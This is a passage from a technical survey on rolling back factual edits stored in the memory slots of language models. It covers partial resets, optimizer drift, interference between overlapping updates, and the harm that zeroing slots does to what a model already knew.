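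The reset could not have affected some of the 622. Of the 4,000 paraphrases, 78 read none of the changes made for their own fact, and about 70 of these failed even with every change active. The other eight or so succeeded because the model was already likely to give the answer or because a change made for another fact helped.

The experiment shows that a small, complete list can be enough to undo an edit. Cai and colleagues had such a list because they stored each change under its exact n-gram. They did not test what happens when an operator switches off only some of a fact's changes.

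### How an edit divides its change among slots

Their editing method does make it possible to estimate what a partial reset would leave. Cai and colleagues first work out how the memory's output should change for each wording, and then solve for changes to the n-gram vectors that produce it:

$$\min_U \; \lVert AU - B \rVert_F^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \lVert u_j \rVert^2 .$$

Each row of $B$ is the desired change for one wording. The matrix $A$ records which n-grams each wording reads. Row $j$ of $U$, written $u_j$, is the change to n-gram $j$, and $\lambda_j$ is a penalty that is larger for short or common n-grams.

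Suppose a rare two-token name appears in five wordings, each with different words before the name. All five contain the same two-token n-gram, but each has its own three-token and four-token n-grams. Cai and colleagues' settings for rare phrases give penalties of about 0.41, 0.11 and 0.06 for the three lengths. The change to each n-gram is proportional to the number of wordings that contain it, divided by its penalty. For each wording, the two-token n-gram therefore provides 31% of the desired change, the three-token n-gram 23% and the four-token n-gram 43%. The penalties keep the total 3% below the desired change.

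The table shows how much of the desired change stays active after different resets. The last column is for a new wording that shares only the two-token run.

| Runs reset | Wording used for the edit | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 31% |
| Three and four tokens | 31% | 31% |
| Two tokens | 66% | 0% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

An operator who resets the other slots but not the shared two-token slot leaves nearly a third of the edit active wherever the name appears. Resetting only the shared slot removes the edit completely from new wordings but leaves two thirds of it in the original ones. A test that used only new wordings would miss what remains.

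Whether 31% is enough to produce the false answer depends on the model's margin. The edits succeeded on about 97% of unseen paraphrases, which suggests that part of the change is often enough. But many real names have more than two tokens, so a paraphrase may also share the longer runs and receive more than 31%.

### How the optimizer blurs the list of changed slots

Developers usually build the list of changed slots from the model's reads, as in sparse memory finetuning. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) sets the gradients of all unselected slots to zero before the optimizer runs, and states that this leaves the unused slots unchanged. This is true for plain gradient descent, which moves a parameter in proportion to its current gradient, but not for every optimizer.

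An optimizer with momentum keeps a running sum $m$ of past gradients and uses it to move the slot's value $v$:

$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + g, \qquad v \leftarrow v - \eta m .$$

Here $g$ is the current gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose a slot is trainable for one step and then drops out of the selection, so its gradient is zero afterward. It moves by $\eta g$ in the first step, $0.9\,\eta g$ in the second, $0.81\,\eta g$ in the third, and so on, for a total of $10\,\eta g$. Nine tenths of this movement happens after the slot has left the selection. If the operator restores the slot right after the first step but leaves $m$ in place and continues training, the slot will still move $9\,\eta g$ away from its restored value.

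AdamW also divides each movement by a running estimate of the gradient's size. With common settings, that estimate fades much more slowly than the momentum, so the drift follows nearly the same pattern. *ANCORA* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, says the drift lasts about ten more steps. After ten steps, the slot in this example has made about two thirds of its total movement.

*Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (2023) reports the effect in the neurons of trained networks instead of memory slots. Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, kept changing neurons that had stopped responding to any input. Gradient descent without momentum did not have this problem.

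Weight decay changes even slots that the update never selected, so a list of selected slots does not show these changes. At each step, it multiplies every value by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay strength. With $\eta = 0.0005$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, a slot that receives no gradient shrinks by about 5% over 1,000 steps.

Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, trained a small model on medical exam questions. The model had three memory layers of 16,384 slots each, and they selected up to 512 slots per layer at each step. Because they combined masked gradients with AdamW, the changed slots may differ from the selected ones, but they did not measure how far the unselected slots moved.

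Over the whole run, a list of changed slots would have offered little advantage over a copy of the full table. Training on 60,000 examples three times, in batches of 16, takes 11,250 steps, enough to select each slot about 350 times on average. Each step selected about 1.4 million of the 44 million values, but almost all 44 million may have changed by the end. Saving the whole table would have taken only about 88 megabytes, at two bytes per value.

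Lin and colleagues reduced forgetting in sparse memory finetuning by switching from AdamW to plain gradient descent, which is consistent with this kind of interference. They saw no similar benefit in full finetuning, which changes every parameter anyway. They did not report whether unselected slots had moved, so the loss of AdamW's adaptive step sizes could also explain the improvement.

A developer who wants adaptive steps can use an optimizer that skips unselected slots. One example is SparseAdam in PyTorch, a software library for training neural networks. According to the PyTorch documentation, SparseAdam updates parameters and their running averages only where the gradient is not zero. Standard Adam treats a zero as an ordinary gradient value and keeps moving the parameter. SparseAdam requires gradients in a sparse format, so setting entries of an ordinary gradient to zero is not enough.

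### Testing for remnants

If the operator cannot compare the table with an exact earlier copy, they have only the model's behaviour as evidence. They should test both the wordings used in the update and new ones, since a partial reset can remove the update's effect on either group and leave it on the other. These tests can also show remnants of changes outside the slots, in the backbone or the readout.

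Indirect questions can reveal a remnant that direct questions miss, but they need careful interpretation because a model can fail them even while the edits are active. One CounterFact-style example, from a collection called MQuAKE, changes Fernando Santos's citizenship to the United Kingdom and makes Emmerson Mnangagwa the UK's head of state, then asks who is head of state of the country where Santos holds citizenship. Cai and colleagues made the edits for 3,000 such cases and tested the model with the edits still active. It gave the revised answer in 9.5% of cases when it had to answer the two-step questions directly, and in 36.9% when it could reason in writing first.

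A likely reason is that writing out an intermediate step puts the relevant name into the text, and the model then reads the changed slots. An operator testing for removal should therefore let the model reason in writing. Even then, a correct answer is weak evidence that the false facts are gone, because the model often failed to use them when they were fully in place.

Margins can reveal a weakened edit that no longer changes the answer. The operator should compare them with the reference model's margins, since both too little and too much correction are errors. Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026), in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, provide an example of possible overcorrection. They worked with GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which have no memory slots. They reversed each edit with a second edit that swapped the old and new answers, rather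 than restoring the old parameters. Across three editing methods, the models again preferred the original answer on the main prompt in about 99% to 100% of cases.

Other measures show that this was not a clean rollback. After an edit with FT-L, which finetunes a single layer, GPT-J assigned the correct answer the higher probability on only 10.2% of prompts about related subjects. After the reversing edit, this rose to 99.3%, compared with about 84% after reversals with the other two methods. These prompts have the same correct answer as the original fact. For Darrieux, they are about other French speakers, so a model that has become too likely to answer "French" would pass them all, which probably explains the unusually high score.

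Caddeo and colleagues also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. The median was 2% above the original model's after the FT-L edit and 8% above it after the reversal, so by this measure the second edit moved the model further from its original state.

A more demanding test is to search for a prompt that brings the withdrawn fact back. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) developed such a search for the opposite purpose, to recover the original answers from models that still contained edits. They tested it on three models without memory slots, edited with five methods that change dense feed-forward layers. For each edited model, they trained a prefix of 16 vectors on 1,000 facts, without changing the model's parameters, then put it before prompts about 1,000 other facts. The prefix restored the original model's top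 prediction for 80.07% of the test facts on average. Prefixes made of ordinary text, which work without access to the model's internals, restored 49.0%.

These results show that a model can stop giving an answer to ordinary prompts but still give it in response to a suitable prompt. An operator could adapt the method to look for false facts after a reset, but would need many withdrawn edits, some for learning the prefix and others for testing it. A prefix learned from the same fact it was meant to test could supply the answer itself.

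The search also needs a control, because Baser and colleagues found that their prefixes improved recall even in unedited models, raising the share of correct answers across the three models from 35.8% to 55.1%. A prefix that draws out the false answers therefore doesn't prove that part of the update survived the reset. The operator should train a second prefix in the same way on the reference model. If the false answers appear for 30% of test facts after the reset and for 28% in the reference model, the prefix probably accounts for most of them. If the reference model gives them for only 5%, the reset has probably left part of the update behind.

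## What a reset does to other updates stored in the same slots

Resetting slots to remove a false fact may also weaken or erase other updates that changed the same slots, so the rollback may not be clean even if every trace of the false fact is gone. For example, after the false edit to Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, the operator may have taught the model her film roles and facts about people with similar names. A clean rollback would leave these later updates as they would have been without the false edit.

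### How a later update depends on an earlier one

When two updates have changed the same slot, restoring its old value or zeroing it erases both changes. Subtracting the first change keeps the second, so it looks better. But the size of the second change depends on what the slot contained at the time, so the result may differ from what the second update alone would have produced.

Suppose a slot contains a single number, 0.2. Update A raises it to 1. Update B needs the number to be 1.5, so it adds 0.5. The operator then undoes A by subtracting its 0.8, which leaves 0.7 instead of the 1.5 that B needs.

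Without A, update B would have added 1.3, bringing the slot to 1.5. Subtracting A's change keeps the 0.5 that B added, but B needs 1.3 once A is gone.

Subtracting can also go too far. Suppose A raised the slot from 0.2 to 1, and B was a correction that brought it back to 0.2. Subtracting A's change of 0.8 then gives −0.6, which is 0.8 below the original value. Restoring the original value gives the right answer here, because without A there would have been nothing to correct. A designer might want updates to overlap partly to allow such corrections. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026), which stores user memories in small add-on modules, treats overlap between related information as useful because new information can reinforce or overwrite the old. It aims to isolate only unrelated writes.

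### Why order matters in gradient training

In gradient training, each correction depends on the model's parameters when it is made. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, proposed logging the parameter change from every training batch and subtracting the changes from batches that contained unwanted data. They pointed out that if a model learns from three batches and the operator subtracts the second batch's change, the result differs from a model trained on only the first and third, because the third batch's change would have been different without the second.

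This kind of subtraction has been tested directly in a dense image classifier. Subtracting the updates from a few batches did little harm to the rest of the model, but when updates from more batches were subtracted, the model needed some further training to recover.

Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, separated the part of training that an operator can subtract from the part that depends on order. For one step on update A followed by one step on update B, their expansion gives

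$$v_2 \approx v_0 - \eta\, g_A - \eta\, g_B + \eta^2 H_B\, g_A .$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients of the two updates, both evaluated at the starting values $v_0$. The matrix $H_B$ describes how B's gradient changes as the parameters move. The two terms with a single $\eta$ are the same in either order. The last term is the part of B's change caused by A coming first, and it remains after the operator subtracts A's logged change.

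For example, suppose a slot's value $v$ starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. Update A moves $v$ towards 1, with gradient $v - 1$, and update B moves it towards 2, with gradient $v - 2$.

| Training | After the first step | After the second step | After subtracting A's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| B, then A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B only | 1.0 | – | – |

Subtracting A's change gives the right value, 1.0, only when A came last. When A came first, it had already moved the slot part of the way, so B made a smaller change and the subtraction gives a value 0.25 too low. This shortfall is the last term of the expansion.

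An operator could in principle calculate that term and correct for it. But over a long run, Thudi and colleagues found that calculating even the largest order-dependent terms for one training example costs about as much as training itself when each batch contains one example. They therefore estimate the size of the error instead:

$$e = \eta^2\,\sigma\,\lVert w_t - w_0\rVert\,\frac{t-1}{2},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps, $\lVert w_t - w_0\rVert$ is how far the parameters have moved, and $\sigma$ measures the average curvature of the loss. The estimate is zero after a single step. In image classifiers, it grew almost in proportion to the number of steps, which suggests that an operator who plans to subtract an update should do so early.

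In a memory layer, a later update B can depend on an earlier update A even if the two change none of the same slots. While Lin and colleagues' model trains on B, it reads all the slots that the text selects, including any that A changed. Those slots affect the model's errors on B, which determine the corrections to every slot that B trains, including those that A never changed.

At least slot selection is stable in that model, so B would train the same slots with or without A. This may not hold in a model with several memory layers, such as the one Gupta and colleagues trained.

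Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, studied how the order of training affects later removal. They began with a linear model that learns dataset A and then dataset B, with a penalty for moving away from the first solution, $\theta_A$:

$$\theta_{AB} = \theta_A + (X^\top X + \mu I)^{-1}X^\top(y - X\theta_A).$$

$X$ and $y$ are the inputs and answers in dataset B, $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty, and $I$ is the identity matrix. What the model learns from B depends on $y - X\theta_A$, the errors that the first solution makes on B, so swapping the datasets generally gives a different model. Yu and colleagues then applied gradient ascent to both versions, which trains them to make unwanted answers less likely. They proved that the two models' predictions move apart exponentially with the number of steps, so at most one can stay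 close to a model that never saw the unwanted data.

They found the same dependence in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each model went through the same four training stages, but the stage to be removed, which taught the model to refuse unsafe requests, came first, second, third or last. In some models, the effect of the same removal procedure on mathematical accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order. Removal was almost always slowest when the unwanted stage had come last. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the refusals by 14.9 when that stage had come first, but by only 2.9 when it had come last.

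Restoring slots has the opposite pattern, since the most recent update is the easiest to undo. The proof applies to methods that use only gradients from the unwanted data and ignore the training history. An operator with saved slot values has part of that history, so the proof does not rule out slot-level rollback. The results do show that a removal method tested on one order of updates may behave differently on another.

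### Facts edited in the same batch

Updates can also depend on each other when an operator makes them at the same time. Cai and colleagues edit facts in batches of 100 and calculate all the changes in a batch together. The minimisation problem described earlier has a unique solution:

$$U^* = (A^\top A + \Lambda)^{-1}A^\top B .$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the matrices from that problem, not the two updates discussed above. $A$ has a 1 where a wording (row) reads an n-gram (column) and a 0 elsewhere, and $B$ contains the change each wording needs. The entries of $A^\top A$ are the numbers of wordings that read each pair of n-grams together, which measure the overlaps. For each n-gram, $A^\top B$ contains the sum of the changes needed by all the wordings that read it. $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of penalties, and $U^*$ contains the resulting changes to the n-grams.

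Suppose two facts have one wording each. Each wording reads a private slot that the other does not read, and both read a third, shared slot. Each needs a total change of 1, and the penalties are equal and close to zero. With the columns in the order private slot 1, private slot 2, shared slot,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad U^*\approx\begin{pmatrix}1/3\\1/3\\2/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

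The shared slot gets the largest change because changing it helps both facts. The operator then wants to remove fact 1.

| Action | Private slot 1 | Private slot 2 | Shared slot | Total for fact 1 | Total for fact 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Reset private slot 1 and the shared slot | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Reset private slot 1 only | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
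| Solve again for fact 2 alone | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Resetting both of fact 1's slots leaves only a third of fact 2's change in place. Resetting only the slot that the two facts don't share preserves fact 2, but leaves two thirds of fact 1's change in place.

The last row shows the reference model, which never learned fact 1. The prompt for fact 1 still moves by 1/2 there, because the edit for fact 2 uses the shared slot. A clean rollback, as defined earlier, would therefore not return this prompt to its state before the batch, so a complete return is the wrong standard. Resetting only private slot 1 also brings the model closer to the reference model on this prompt than the result of 2/3 suggests.

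Another option is to subtract only fact 1's contribution from each slot, which is possible because the solution is linear in $B$. Setting fact 2's target to zero gives that contribution, which is 2/3 in fact 1's private slot, 1/3 in the shared slot and −1/3 in fact 2's private slot. The negative amount cancels the effect that fact 1 would otherwise have on fact 2's prompt. The subtraction leaves −1/3 in fact 1's private slot, 1/3 in the shared slot and 2/3 in fact 2's private slot, so the total is 0 for fact 1 and 1 for fact 2.

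This removes fact 1's effect completely and keeps all of fact 2's. But it requires changing fact 2's private slot, which would not appear on a list of the slots that fact 1 reads. The operator would also need to have saved the matrices for the batch, and the result still differs from the reference model, where the prompt for fact 1 moves by 1/2. The calculation also assumes that the retrieved vectors are simply added together. In Engram, the gate depends on all of them together, so their contributions would not separate exactly.

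Some facts have no private slots. If a subject's name has four or more tokens, all the n-grams that Cai and colleagues change lie inside the name, so every fact about that subject uses the same ones. Cai and colleagues prove that when two facts use exactly the same n-grams but require different changes, no edit can make both changes exactly. If both facts have the same number of wordings and the penalties are small, the solution is roughly the average of the two changes. Resetting the slots for one fact would then also remove the other.

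At the other extreme, two facts have no n-grams in common. Cai and colleagues prove that the joint solution then splits into independent parts, so resetting one fact's slots leaves the changes for the other exactly as they would have been without the first. However, facts can also be linked indirectly. If fact 1 shares a slot with fact 2, and fact 2 shares a different slot with fact 3, then fact 3's changes depend on fact 1. If each fact also has a private slot and needs a change of 1, fact 3's private slot changes by 0.5, compared with 0.4 without fact 1 in the batch.

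### Why one running total is not enough

Cai and colleagues start each new batch from the memory edited in the previous one and add the new changes to those already stored. They keep one cumulative change for each n-gram, which is enough to run the model but not to undo a single edit to a shared slot.

Suppose the operator in the two-fact example edits the facts one after the other. The edit for fact 1 adds 1/2 to its private slot and 1/2 to the shared slot. The change to the shared slot also moves fact 2's prompt by 1/2, so the second edit needs only another 1/2. It adds 1/4 to private slot 2 and 1/4 to the shared slot, which brings the shared slot's total to 3/4.

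If fact 2 had come first, the shared slot would also have ended at 3/4, so the stored number doesn't show whether fact 1 contributed 1/2 or 1/4. Switching off the whole 3/4 leaves fact 2 with only the 1/4 in its private slot.

A separate record of each edit would let the operator subtract exactly what the first edit added, but that would leave 1/4 in each of fact 2's two slots, half the required change. The operator would have to solve for fact 2 again to get the full change. Any later edits that share slots with fact 2 might need to be solved again too.

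### How often edits share slots

After 5,000 CounterFact edits, Cai and colleagues counted how many n-grams they had changed for more than one fact.

| | Total | Involved in sharing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed n-grams | 22,778 | 285 | 1.25% |
| Edited facts | 5,000 | 433 | 8.66% |
| Facts whose edit failed on its own prompt | 49 | 48 | 98% |

The proportion of facts is much higher than the proportion of n-grams because each fact uses several n-grams and each shared n-gram belongs to at least two facts. The proportion of facts matters more to an operator, because switching off all the changes from a randomly chosen edit among the 5,000 has about a one in twelve chance of removing part of another edit.

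About 11% of the facts with a shared n-gram failed, compared with one of the 4,567 others. Conflicting targets are a likely explanation, although Cai and colleagues did not test this by varying which facts shared n-grams. All 5,000 edits were active during the test, so the failures reflect interference from adding edits, not from removing them.

Their test of switching off changes does not fill this gap. When they switched off a fact's own changes, they did not test the other facts that shared its slots, and the random control excluded every change that the tested fact used.

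The count also covers only n-grams that Cai and colleagues selected for editing, all of which end at the last token of a subject's name. A prompt can read another fact's changes elsewhere in the sentence. When Cai and colleagues sorted paraphrases by the changes each one read, one group read changes made for other facts as well as their own. Switching off another fact's changes could affect these prompts even if the two facts share no selected n-grams.

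Storing changes under exact n-grams also prevents hash collisions from adding to the overlap. *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (2026) addresses these collisions. Collisions between changed n-grams would probably be a small problem at this scale. If the 22,778 n-grams were divided evenly among three lengths, with eight tables of 16 million slots for each length, a changed n-gram would have about a 0.4% chance of sharing at least one slot with another changed n-gram. Collisions with n-grams in ordinary text would be far more common.

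### Why related updates may overlap more

The 5,000 edits are mostly about different people, places and things, which keeps overlap low. A year of news about one company would mention the company's name repeatedly. If an operator updated a model that has n-gram memory with that news, the model would read the same slots each time the name appeared. Resetting those slots to undo one article could then affect the updates from most of the others.

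Overlap is harder to predict in a memory layer, but some evidence suggests that it grows with the similarity between facts. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) tested a memory whose rows are grouped into experts. Changing only the most active row for a fact was enough to edit it. Among other facts that used the same expert, the edit spilled over in about 5% of cases when their hidden states were least similar to the edited fact's, rising to 21% and then 50% as similarity increased. Random unrelated facts barely changed. The experiments measured the effect of adding an edit, but resetting that row would affect the same facts.

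The effect of a reset on other updates also depends on how many slots each update uses. Lin and colleagues trained 500 of a million slots for each of 1,000 trivia facts. If the method had chosen slots at random, any two facts would have shared an average of 0.25 slots. Even so, about 39% of a given fact's slots would also have been trained for at least one of the other 999 facts.

For documents, Lin and colleagues trained 10,000 slots for each of 1,824 passages. If the slots were chosen at random, two passages would share 100 slots on average, and the average slot would change about 18 times. Almost every slot changed for one passage would also change for another. The passages came from Wikipedia documents cited for only 100 questions, so many were probably about the same subject, which could raise the overlap. Lin and colleagues did not measure how many slots the updates actually shared.

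Smaller tables, such as Gupta and colleagues', fill up sooner. If each batch changes 512 of the 16,384 slots, even a method that avoided reusing slots for as long as possible would have no unused ones left after 32 batches. Every later update would change slots that an earlier one had already changed.

An operator could try to reduce overlap by choosing slots that other updates do not use. Lin and colleagues came close to testing this when they ranked slots against those the model read for the whole set of trivia facts, rather than for ordinary web text. This ranking gives low scores to slots that many of the new facts share. The model learned slightly less and forgot significantly more of its earlier knowledge, because the ranking no longer protected slots the model needs for ordinary text. Keeping new updates apart can therefore conflict with protecting old knowledge, at least with this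 simple ranking.

Some methods deliberately tune the stored values of related facts to work together. *User as Engram* (2026) stores facts about individual users in an n-gram memory, with about 16 slots per fact. When many facts about one user are active, the model reads their slots together and the facts interfere with one another. Beyond about 30 facts per user, the method therefore optimizes all of the user's slots jointly, which keeps recall high as the number of facts grows. But each fact's values are then tuned to work with the full set, so removing one fact could make recall of the others less accurate, even if the operator resets only that fact's slots.

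*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly tested removing some edits while keeping others, but in dense layers rather than memory slots. Without a saved copy of the original parameters, the method breaks an edited weight matrix into components and learns which entries of the largest ones to shrink to remove the unwanted edits. In GPT-2 XL, after edits with the ROME method, the model's answers on the edits to be kept matched its earlier answers 74% of the time. Removing the largest components entirely gave a match of 21%, and a baseline that edited the model again gave 85%.

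Jiang and colleagues conclude that edits are separable when their number is moderate, but about a quarter of the answers they wanted to keep changed in this test. An operator with a record of each slot's changes has far more information than their method uses, but would still have to test the remaining edits after a reset, starting with those that share slots with the removed edit.

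## When a reset damages what the model knew before the update

Suppose an operator resets the slots that changed with the Darrieux edit, then finds that the model no longer gives French as Montesquieu's native language. The edit may have broken that answer and the reset failed to repair it, or the reset may have broken an answer that survived the edit. The operator needs to reset more slots in the first case, but in the second should have reset fewer slots or set them to different values.

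To tell these cases apart, the operator can ask the same question of three versions of the model.

| Before the update | With the update | After the reset | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | The update did harm and the reset repaired it |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The reset did harm |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The reset missed the update's harm or added its own |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The reset removed a gain that came with the update |

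The last case does not count as damage, because a model that never had the update would also get the question wrong. If other updates came later, the reference model replaces the version from before the update.

### Harm from the update

If an update changed only slots, restoring all of them repairs any harm it did, but restoring the slots for a single fact may repair much less. CounterFact pairs each unrelated prompt with one edit. After Cai and colleagues made their 2,000 CounterFact edits, 567 unrelated prompts failed. For 452 of these (79.7%), all the changes the model read had been made for other facts, so undoing the paired edit would probably not have repaired them.

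On another 36 prompts, the model read only the paired edit's changes. It read both kinds on 35 and none on 44. Cai and colleagues suggest that rounding differences between runs may have reversed a few close answers in the last group. The claim that restoring every slot would repair the rest is based on how restoring works, not on a measurement.

Restoring slots also removes accidental improvements. In another experiment, Cai and colleagues made 2,000 edits from ZsRE, a collection of factual questions, and tested 11,379 unrelated prompts. On average, 5.25% of a case's prompts went from right to wrong and 0.92% went from wrong to right. Restoring every slot would reverse both changes, so accuracy would rise by 4.33 points rather than 5.25.

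An update can also change a model's internal states a great deal without making its answers worse. Wu (2026), in *Delta N-gram*, left the pretrained n-gram table of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next untouched and put all new information into a separate patch. The model reads the sum of the two, $T^0 + \Delta$. For each slot that a new text maps to, a small network called the writer produces target values $v_a$ and strengths $\beta_a$ between 0 and 1, one pair for each of the $n$ times the slot occurs in the text. The slot's patch then becomes

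$$\Delta \leftarrow (1-w)\,\Delta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_a \beta_a v_a, \qquad w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_a \beta_a .$$

Setting a slot's patch to zero brings back its pretrained value, so this operation counts as restoring, not zeroing.

Wu wrote 35,000 short examples from seven word-inflection tasks into one patch. He then measured drift, the relative change in the model's hidden states, on 128 unrelated maths prompts. Nearly all the drift near the memory's entry point came from eight slots. Every example contained a colon followed by a line break, and every maths prompt ended with those two tokens, so the model read the same eight slots for both. The patches on these slots were 4.4 to 10 times as large as the pretrained values.

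| Maths prompts | Before writing | After 35,000 writes | After restoring eight slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift at layer 2 | 0% | 188.0% | 2.9% |
| Drift at the final hidden state | 0% | 41.8% | 18.8% |
| Loss on the correct answers (lower is better) | 0.904 | 0.846 | 0.902 |

Despite the drift, the model had become slightly better at predicting the maths answers. Restoring the eight slots removed almost all of this gain and most of the drift. The first column shows that the reset had almost returned the model to its original performance, but an operator who compared only the last two columns would conclude that it had done harm.

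In this system, restoring slots at the end gives the same patch as never having written to them, because a write to one slot cannot affect another. The writer reads each new text through the model with an empty patch, so its targets do not depend on earlier writes, and the strength for a slot depends only on the text and that slot's own history. This guarantee does not hold for a second writer Wu trained, which reads the text with the current patch in place. Even with the first writer, later writes may differ after a reset, because the strength depends on how many times the slot has changed, and clearing the patch does not clear that count.

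Wu tested a smaller prototype whose memory table started empty, so the results concern an earlier update, not pretrained knowledge. In each of 16 trials, Wu wrote one fact and then a second. At one stage of training, the model correctly answered 14 of the 16 questions about the first facts and 12 of the 16 about the second. Wu then restored ten slots for the wording of the question template to their values before the second write. This repaired the harm to the first facts, with all 16 questions now answered correctly, but it undid most of the second write, with only 2 of 16 answered correctly.

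### Harm from zeroing

In the earlier example, update A moved the slot a distance of 0.32 from its original value of $(0.4, -0.2)$, but zeroing the slot leaves it 0.45 away. Zeroing brings a slot closer to its original value only if the update moved it farther than that value is from zero. The changes to Wu's eight slots were large enough, but a small correction to a slot with a large pretrained value would not be.

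A slot's distance from its original value is only a rough guide to the effect on the model's output. Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, compared two ways of scaling compressed slots. Scaling each slot to its original length changed the output less than scaling it to be as close as possible to its original value.

In a memory layer, a zeroed slot also keeps its share of the weights, because the keys have not changed and the model still selects the slot. If two slots have weights of 0.73 and 0.27 and values of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, zeroing the second slot's value leaves the first slot's weight at 0.73 and changes the weighted sum from $(0.73, 0.54)$ to $(0.73, 0)$.

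The closest evidence on the damage from zeroing comes from experiments that switched off a whole memory. Cheng and colleagues suppressed Engram's output in a trained model and left the backbone unchanged. The model kept 29–44% of its original scores on factual benchmarks, but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the text contains the answers.

Cheng and colleagues warn that this test creates a mismatch between training and use, because the backbone learned to work with the memory in place. The lower scores therefore reflect both the loss of stored facts and the backbone's response to an unfamiliar input. With Engram working normally, their 27-billion-parameter model scored only 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, than a model of the same size trained without it. Evidently, a model without the memory can learn much of the same material elsewhere in its network.

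In a similar test, Han and colleagues made every lookup return zero in three released models. The table shows each score before and after the change. PopQA tests knowledge of little-known subjects, GSM8K tests school maths, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Model | PopQA | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 44.2 → 20.9 | 88.2 → 82.2 | 96.4 → 95.8 | 97.6 → 90.2 |
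| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 36.3 → 26.6 | 86.8 → 85.9 | 87.6 → 83.0 | 95.7 → 94.5 |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 26.6 → 11.8 | 80.8 → 28.5 | 90.8 → 13.0 | 68.9 → 9.1 |

The first two models lost facts about little-known subjects but kept most of their other abilities. LongCat-Flash-Lite collapsed, with an MMLU score close to the 25% expected from guessing. A likely reason is that its backbone's only input is the average of the token's own embedding and twelve vectors retrieved from memory, so zeroing the tables removes twelve of the thirteen vectors. The other two models, by contrast, add the memory's output to an existing hidden state.

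If an operator zeroed all twelve slots that LongCat-Flash-Lite reads at the end of a name, that position would lose as much memory as in Han and colleagues' test, but other positions would keep theirs. Switching off separately stored changes, as Cai and colleagues did in this model, avoids this loss.

The damage may be hard to notice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, found that zeroing DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's tables lowered its PopQA score by 36.8 points, from 52.4 to 15.6. The model's answers remained well formed but contained the wrong facts, so an operator who checked only for fluency would have missed the problem. The drop was larger than the one Han and colleagues measured, but the two teams' scores for the intact model also differ, so they probably ran the benchmark differently.

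Some models barely use their memory. *Think Twice* (2026), a report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes n-gram memories whose gates almost closed during training. After post-training, the average gate value was at most 0.0141, and the memory changed the hidden state by less than 0.85% of its size. *Think Twice* concludes that removing the memory would do almost no harm.

The damage can also depend on which layer loses the memory's output. In *TIDE*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) built a model in which every layer reads from the same tables, with rows for individual tokens instead of n-grams. They removed the memory's output from one layer at a time and measured perplexity on three collections of text. Removing it at layer 0 raised perplexity by more than 1,000% on all three. At layer 1 the increase was 8–13%, and at each of layers 4 to 12 it was below about 2%. Jaiswal and colleagues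 suggest that what the first layers read stays in the hidden state, which makes the next few readings partly redundant. Zeroing a slot in this model would remove its content from every layer, including layer 0, but only for one token.

These experiments give only a rough upper bound on the harm from zeroing a few slots. They do not measure that harm, because most text would read none of the zeroed slots. The bound could also be exceeded, because zeroing some of the slots in a retrieved vector changes the vector's direction, which can move the context gate up or down.

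### Which slots are most costly to lose

A busy slot is not necessarily an important one. Chen and colleagues estimated how much an error in one retrieved slot adds to the squared error in the memory's output:

$$\text{added error} \approx G\,\tau\,\lVert e\rVert^2\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{\lVert \hat e - e\rVert^2}{\lVert e\rVert^2}.$$

Here $e$ is the slot's correct value, $\hat e$ is the value the model reads instead, $G$ is the sum of the squared gates at that position, and $\tau$ is a constant for each hash head. Zeroing makes $\varepsilon$ equal to 1. Chen and colleagues derived the formula for compression errors, which barely change the gate, so the formula is less reliable for zeroing.

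In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", one gate in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the tokens of "Pianoplayers". The formula squares the gate, so an error of the same size would add roughly 34 to 54 times as much at those tokens as at "The".

The pattern held across 4,000 PopQA questions. Chen and colleagues counted how often each slot came up in a sample of 115 million tokens. In the first memory module, slots that came up more than 1,000 times accounted for 32% of the lookups for two-token runs but 3.8% of the estimated importance. Slots that never came up in the sample accounted for 14% of the lookups and 23% of the importance. Zeroing a busy slot may therefore do little harm each time the model reads it, while zeroing the slots for a rare name could remove most of what the model knows about that subject.

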